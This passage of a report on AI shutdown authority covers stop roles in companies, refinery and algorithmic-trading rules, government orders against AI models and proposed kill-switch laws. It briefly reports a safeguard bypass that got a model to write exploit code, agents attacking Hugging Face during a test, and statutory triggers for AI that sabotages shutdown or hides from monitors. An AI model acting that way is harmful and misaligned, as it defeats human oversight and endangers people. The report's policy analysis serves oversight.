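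| Any employee | Sees the results first-hand, but only a small part of them | Immediate | Usually weak | Mistaking an unusual action for a fault, or staying silent |

The engineer on call is the best choice for most stops, because speed and knowledge of the controls matter most in the first few minutes. The security team should also be able to order a stop, so that the decision doesn't depend on the people who built the assistant. The product owner may order a stop too, but shouldn't be able to block one. Perez notes that whoever profits from keeping a system running may lack an incentive to interrupt it.

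Giving every employee the power to stop the whole assistant would lead to more mistaken stops. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it worried that pranksters would press them. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. A company can avoid choosing between these risks by letting employees pause their own department's workflows and giving them one phone number to call for everything else.

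### Permission that nobody uses

People who are allowed to stop a machine may still not do it. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but showing staff how to report a fault is easy enough to be worth doing.

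On 6 August 2012, a pipe was leaking in the unit that processes crude oil at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Workers removed insulation from the pipe while the unit kept running. The pipe ruptured and a fire broke out.

Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority to stop unsafe work. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that some workers were uncomfortable and recommended shutting down the unit, but nobody formally used that authority. The workers left the decision to the managers present. One worker gave this reason for dropping the argument: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

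Workers at Richmond had successfully used the same authority in smaller matters, such as missing protective equipment or unsafe weather. Stopping a whole unit was much harder when the group seemed to agree on keeping it running. The Board also cited a 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, which found that they directly intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw.

The Board recommended deciding the criteria for a shutdown in advance, so that people in an emergency only have to check whether the criteria apply. This is sensible, but people can ignore written criteria. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and try again if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report in which pilots did so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Aviation has responded with automatic warnings that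 are difficult to ignore.

For the example assistant, one criterion could be that a confidential document has reached the wrong customer. Another could be that nobody can explain a fault within two minutes. If software can detect a condition, it should alert the engineer on call or stop the worker automatically.

### California's refinery rule

After the fire, California wrote a new safety standard for refineries, which took effect in October 2017. Section 5189.1(q)(5) of the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* allows any employee, including a contractor's, to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Any employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut down all or part of it because of a safety hazard. The qualified operator in charge, who has completed the employer's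 training and shown the ability to do the job safely, may order the shutdown.

Other parts of the standard support these powers. The employer must document the recommendations and the shutdowns, and state in its operating procedures which conditions require an emergency shutdown. Before restarting after a partial or unplanned shutdown, the employer must carry out a safety review with the help of an operating employee who currently works in the unit.

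Workers did recommend a shutdown in 2012, so the right to recommend one would probably not have been enough. The operator's explicit authority, the conditions set in advance and the record matter more. The record makes it harder to ignore a recommendation quietly. The Chemical Safety Board had wanted the state to go further and let workers stop work they considered unsafe until the employer resolved the matter or the regulator intervened.

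Amendments that went to a public hearing in January 2026 would not change the stop-work rules, according to the summary in the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Notice of Proposed Action*.

A company can easily adapt this arrangement. Any employee may recommend stopping the assistant, and the on-call engineer, the equivalent of the qualified operator, may order a shutdown. The engineer records each recommendation and the reason for accepting or rejecting it.

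### EU rules for algorithmic trading

Investment firms that trade by computer program face a problem closer to that of an AI service, because a faulty program can send thousands of orders before anyone understands the cause. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017) covers all four roles.

| Article | What the firm must arrange | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | The trader in charge and an independent risk function both monitor trading live, with alerts within five seconds | Noticing |
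| 2(2) | Compliance staff can always contact the people who have access to the kill function, or have direct access themselves | Ordering |
| 3(4) | Risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the traders | Ordering |
| 12 | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues | Carrying out |
| 14 | The firm has a policy for using the kill function, can shut down its programs without disrupting the market, and tests these arrangements every year | Carrying out |
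| 15(3) | After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated staff member re-enables it | Restarting |

The kill function in Article 12 only cancels orders that are still waiting. A faulty program could still send new ones, and completed trades remain. For the example assistant, the equivalent would be deleting the queue without halting the workers or disabling the triggers. Firms therefore also need the shutdown arrangements in Article 14.

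Article 2(2) does not cover the case where a compliance officer phones the person with access to the kill function and that person refuses to use it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018), which supervises banks, goes further and expects a firm's risk function to have the authority to challenge algorithmic trading and ultimately restrict it. It also expects the kill-switch procedure to name the people who may restart trading.

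Even in algorithmic trading, which is closely regulated, it isn't always clear who has authority. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, examined ten trading firms. Some lists of trading programs didn't name the people approved to operate them, some controls had no clearly documented owner, and some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the traders. An AI service's table of who may order a shutdown will develop similar gaps unless somebody keeps it up to date.

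### One person or two

If two people must approve a shutdown, one may catch the other's mistake, and a single angry employee or successful impostor can't halt the service. Sharing the decision may also make people less afraid of blame.

The main disadvantage of requiring two people to order a shutdown is that two are harder to reach than one. Suppose a company authorises four people, and each independently has a 50% chance of answering the phone at 02:00. There is a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one answers, but only a 69% chance that at least two do. The check is also weaker than it looks if one person defers to the other, as people tend to do in a group under pressure.

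Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong stop. Let p be the probability that the fault is real. If a justified stop would save an amount H overall and a mistaken one would cost C, stopping makes sense when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose that pausing the purchasing department's workflow by mistake would cost €200 in staff time, while a justified pause would save €5,000. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds about 4%, so one person with a reasonable suspicion should be able to order it.

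Suppose that rebuilding the index after a mistaken deletion would cost €40,000. Deleting a frozen index might save only another €10,000, so the company should be at least 80% sure that deletion is right. There is also time to ask a colleague, because the freeze has stopped the assistant from searching the index.

One person should be able to order a small, reversible stop, but a large or destructive one should need approval from two. The European Commission's trading rules also reserve a double check for a decision that can wait. Under Article 15(6), a firm can submit an order its own controls have blocked only if the risk function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. Article 12 has no such condition for cancelling orders.

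Stopping the whole assistant is reversible but affects everyone who uses it, so two people should normally approve it. The engineer on call can halt the background processes on their own authority while contacting a colleague about stopping the rest. If nobody answers within two minutes, the engineer should be free to stop everything and explain the decision afterwards, because otherwise a colleague who couldn't be reached would block the shutdown.

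### What the deployer can't stop

A company that deploys an AI service can suspend its own use of it, but can't control the provider's servers or see what data the provider has retained.

Under Article 4 of the trading rules, an investment firm that uses bought-in software remains fully responsible for its obligations and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet them. A deployer can likewise keep responsibility for software it buys, whatever its own legal duties, by settling five matters in its contract with the provider.

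| Term | What the contract should fix |
|---|---|
| Contacts | An emergency contact who answers day and night, a backup that doesn't rely on the provider's own product, and the people at the deployer whose orders the provider will accept |
| Deadlines | Separate limits for answering, stopping and confirming, such as 5 minutes, 15 minutes and 24 hours |
| Parts covered | Model requests, background requests, scheduled tasks, stored credentials, indexing and any work by subcontractors |
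| Proof of the stop | A dated statement giving the time of the last model call and the last outside action, and listing anything still running |
| Retention | Which data the provider keeps, for how long and why, when it deletes backups, and how the deployer can preserve evidence first |

The deadlines in the table are suggestions, and a provider may offer a small customer only its standard terms. The customer can still check those terms for all five points and record what is missing. If the provider promises no response time, for instance, the customer should plan to rely on its own controls.

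The contract should also require the provider to tell the deployer's emergency contact if it suspends the service on its own initiative. Both sides should test the phone numbers at night, as Article 16 requires trading firms to do with their out-of-hours contacts.

### An authority table for the example assistant

The company could put its decisions on one page and keep a printed copy beside the kill switch instructions. Every role in the table needs a named deputy. Nobody may veto a reversible stop. If two authorised people disagree, the assistant stays off until the person responsible for the restart decides.

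| Action | Who may order it | People needed | Who carries it out | Who allows the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a stop | Any employee, by phoning the engineer on call | 1 | The engineer records the recommendation and decides | Not applicable |
| Halt a worker that makes more than ten calls on one task | Automatic rule outside the model | 0 | Kill switch | Engineer on call |
| Pause one workflow | Anyone in the department that owns it, the engineer on call or the security officer on duty | 1 | Scheduler | Workflow's owner |
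| Cut off one connector | Engineer on call or security officer | 1 | Kill switch | Head of security |
| Halt all background processes | Engineer on call or security officer | 1 | Kill switch | Product owner and head of security together |
| Stop the whole service | Any two of the engineer on call, security officer, product owner and senior manager on duty | 2, or the engineer alone after two minutes without an answer | Kill switch | Senior manager, once the head of security confirms that the cause is fixed |
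| Ask the provider to stop its part | Engineer on call or security officer | 1 | Provider's emergency contact | Head of security |
| Delete the index, the queue or stored data | Owner of the data and head of security, with the lawyers' approval | 2, without exception | Search team or platform team | Senior manager approves any rebuilding |

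## When a government may order a shutdown

A government can also order a shutdown, even if nobody at the company wants one. On Friday 12 June 2026, a US order led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from every customer, three days after releasing them. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive work.

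### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order was an export-control directive, which restricts foreign access to sensitive technology. It required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

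The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Judging by the list in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), customers lost access to Fable 5 on the Claude.ai website, the Claude Platform for programmers, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's other models kept working.

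Withdrawing a model doesn't shut down the services built on it. Suppose the example assistant had used Fable 5. Its crawler would have made 1,824 small passes in the 19 days before the model returned, and its scheduler would have kept adding tasks to the queue. If the orchestrator had been set to switch to another Claude model if Fable 5 failed, the workers would have continued sending emails.

The government was worried about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments,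 but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

The government's case is harder to judge, because it published neither the directive nor a specific security finding. It could reasonably argue for acting early, since Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and waiting for an attack could mean acting too late. Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this bypass added little danger, although the company had an obvious stake in the result. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

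Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's services on 1 July, and on the cloud platforms soon afterwards. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

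The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. The government had no more suitable law to use. Perez found no US law specific to AI that lets a public authority halt a running system. An executive order from early June expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing of new models. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under a voluntary agreement.

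### Stop powers in the EU, Korea and Vietnam

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Most of these target something narrower than the AI system, such as a public service or a licence. Three provide a way to stop a running system: the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law on information technology, and Vietnam's 2025 law on AI.

| Provision | Who must act | Which authority can compel a stop | Applies from |
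|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14(4)(e) | The provider builds in a way to halt the system, and the deployer's human overseer can use it | None | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| EU, Article 20 | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaks the Act | None under this article | As above |
| EU, Article 26(5) | The deployer suspends use if it has reason to consider the system a risk | None under this article | As above |
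| EU, Article 79 | The provider, deployer or other operator that receives the order | National market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, Article 93(1)(c) | The provider of a general-purpose model | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| Korea, Article 60(3) | The developer, user or service provider | The head of any central government agency | Already in force |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer and the provider | The competent state agency | 1 March 2026, with grace periods for older systems |

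#### The EU

Articles 14, 20 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in sensitive decisions such as hiring. Handling supplier emails would probably not make the example assistant high-risk, but ranking job applicants for the personnel department might.

None of these three duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates and explains that the delay allows time to write technical standards. The amendments did not postpone the enforcement powers in Articles 79 and 93. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

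Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can require its operator to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the operator doesn't, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. This power is probably of limited use against high-risk systems until the rules specific to them apply, because few other duties cover them. It is more useful against practices that are already illegal. For example, the Slovenian regulator AKOS says a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

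Article 79 is also slow, because it gives the operator up to 15 working days (three weeks) to comply. At full speed, the example assistant's workers would make about 1.45 million calls to other systems in that time.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind on which many services run. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

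Once the postponed duties apply, it will mainly be up to companies to decide whether to suspend a high-risk system. A deployer will have to judge whether normal use presents a risk, although it usually can't inspect the model and relies on the provider's instructions. If it suspends its own use, other customers can keep using the system.

#### Korea

Korea's Article 60 lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The science minister may recommend that companies build a shutdown function, but can't require it under this article, so an agency could order a company to use a shutdown function it hasn't built. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because many agencies share it and no dedicated organisation supports it.

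A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, doesn't fill this gap. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

#### Vietnam

Vietnam has the clearest division of duties. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. A state agency can also require suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary. The definition of a serious incident, as published by Viet Nam News, includes events likely to cause significant damage, so the authorities can act before anyone is hurt.

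Systems in use before March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). During this period the authorities can still suspend a system they consider likely to cause serious harm.

#### Background processes and proof

None of these provisions mentions scheduled jobs, queues, credentials or search indexes. Korea's comes closest to covering them, because it lists the operation of the technology separately from the services offered to outsiders. The word "system" in the EU and Vietnamese laws, read broadly, could cover everything behind the interface, but a company could close only its chat window and argue that it had suspended use. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define a safe state.

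The provisions also don't require proof that a system has stopped. The EU rules require companies to notify one another and the authorities, but Perez found no duty to confirm that the system is no longer running. Vietnamese agencies must "receive, verify, and guide" the handling of incidents, which could include checking a suspension, but Article 12 doesn't specify how. A company that receives an order should ask which processes it covers and keep its own evidence that they stopped, such as logs from the connected systems.

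### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would give the government a dedicated power to stop AI systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a security test.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

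- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage
- the system concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurred, in which the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

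The last condition has no minimum level of harm, so it might cover an agent that keeps deleting email after its user tells it to stop. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which should rule out a national shutdown in such a case.

In another respect, the trigger is narrow, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered it. The bill probably would not have covered the June withdrawal, because the government was reacting to a possible misuse of Fable 5 and no qualifying incident was known. Yet *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both events.

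Companies would have to maintain four technical capabilities. The table shows how these would apply to a company like the one behind the example assistant if its model provider received the order.

| Capability | Effect on the customer | What could still run |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference, the running of the model | The model returns no more text | Up to 24 calls already requested, the crawler and the schedules |
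| End user access | The customer can't reach the model | The same programs, and perhaps the provider's internal use of the model |
| Suspend one account, user or pattern of use | The chosen requests fail | Everyone else's requests |
| Shut down the technology | The provider's system stops | Programs on the customer's own servers |

The fourth capability might also stop scheduled tasks that the provider runs, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that uses AI to operate autonomously. It would not directly reach a customer's queue or credentials unless the customer were also a covered company.

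The bill would require much stronger proof of compliance than the laws already in force. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its telemetry (the technical records of its operation). It would also have to notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, telemetry, an inspection or another forensic review.

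The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary didn't respond. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

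#### Support and criticism

Five advocacy groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects reliable controls to help American companies win customers. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll suggests that the general idea is popular, but it doesn't show what voters think of the bill's triggers and penalties.

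Perez regards the bill as the US proposal closest to what is needed but identifies several gaps. The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after an incident, not to prevent an imminent one. Orders would go to the company operating the AI, but not to the firms that supply its computing power or carry its requests to other systems. The bill also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting. Both would be easy to add and would matter a great deal to customers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether to wait or find another supplier.

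The House referred the bill to its subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and it had not become law by early October. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Who would decide under other US proposals

California's legislature passed an earlier bill, S.B. 1047, that would have left the shutdown decision to developers. They would have had to build a full shutdown capability and state in advance when they would use it. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

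In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could publish their findings, but the arrangement would be contractual and would not let them order a stop. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits. The accord has no provision for halting a system.

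A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would give a judge the final decision on whether the government could block a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a separate passage that would have overridden some state laws.

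In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block risky training. He also proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Blocking training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but it wouldn't stop workflows that run on an existing one.

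The main choice for deployed systems is whether a court should review an order before or after it takes effect. Waiting for a judge protects companies from mistaken or politically motivated orders. But if a judge took six hours to decide, an agent as busy as the example assistant could make 17,280 calls to other systems in the meantime. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the stop would come before court review, and a company with a good case might lose a week or more of business. A sensible compromise would let an official order a stop for 72 hours, after which only a court could extend it.

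### How harmful AI systems have been stopped

Perez's incident study, which found no stop in about 80% of cases, also gives some idea of how often governments have intervened. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, as of May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

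Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents. In the other 241, the stop came from:

- a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product (76)
- a government agency or other executive authority (58)
- a court (41)
- a platform, cloud company or other infrastructure provider (34)
- a technical control inside the system (32)

Public authorities were responsible for about 41% of the stops. In one of the largest, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after the plane's flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

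Perez also classified the incidents without a stop by what had prevented one. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 92% | 8% |
| Societal | 90% | 10% |
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 83% | 17% |
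| Physical | 20% | 80% |

Across all types of harm, legal authority was missing in 506 of the 632 cases (80%). For agentic systems, the more common gap was technology, which was missing in 30 of 35 cases. New legal powers alone would have done little for most of those systems, because officials would have had no working control to order anyone to use.

The figure for missing legal authority depends heavily on how Perez defined a legal gap. He told the models to include harm from AI-generated content spread on platforms, such as deepfakes. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 28%. That is an extreme assumption, since a law requiring platforms to remove deepfakes would plainly help.

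The finding that most harmful systems kept running is more reliable, but it also has limits. The database contains only reported incidents, and a system that someone stopped before it did much damage is less likely to appear. The finding therefore describes reported failures and does not estimate how often AI systems can be stopped. Perez did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed and changed the classification in five.

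### Orders to infrastructure companies

Perez proposes a law that would let a government agency give emergency orders to the companies that AI agents depend on. These include computing providers, services that host models, and gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The agency could act only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, give reasons, limit disruption to other users and set the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Affected companies would get a prompt review.

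Such a power would be useful if the company running an agent refused to stop it, had lost control of it or couldn't be reached, because the company hosting the agent could still cut it off. To make this work, Perez would require every company whose help might be needed to agree on a shutdown plan before deployment and to maintain the controls at its own site.

To order a shutdown, a government also has to know who runs the system. In July, OpenAI took four days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and until then a government wouldn't have known which company to contact. Better records of who each agent belongs to would be at least as useful as a new legal power.

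The most serious objection is overreach. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but every customer lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign nationals from the rest. A cloud company might also struggle to isolate one agent, and its servers might also run a hospital's patient records or a bank's payments. Suppose a justified stop would save €10 million, while a mistaken one would cost the provider's other customers €30 million. By the earlier formula, the agency should be at least 75% sure of the danger before acting. If the provider can isolate the agent and cut the cost of a mistake to €1 million, that threshold falls to about 9%. The law should therefore require infrastructure companies to test in advance whether they can stop one customer's agents without affecting everyone else.

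Time limits and written reasons would reduce the damage from a wrongful order. If the June directive had expired every seven days unless renewed, the government would have had to justify it again on 19 June and 26 June. If the government had also given its reasons in writing, Anthropic could have challenged them instead of guessing at them from a conversation. But these safeguards work only after the shutdown has begun, so even a company that wins its appeal will have lost days of service.

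People who depend on the service need separate protection. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. This would cost money even without an emergency, because staff would have to practise methods they rarely use. It would also help during ordinary outages, which are much more common than government orders.

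An agency should normally turn to an infrastructure company only after the deployer and the model provider have failed to act, or when there is clearly no time to ask them. It should also have to obtain proof that the target has stopped, because an agent cut off by one host may already be running on another.
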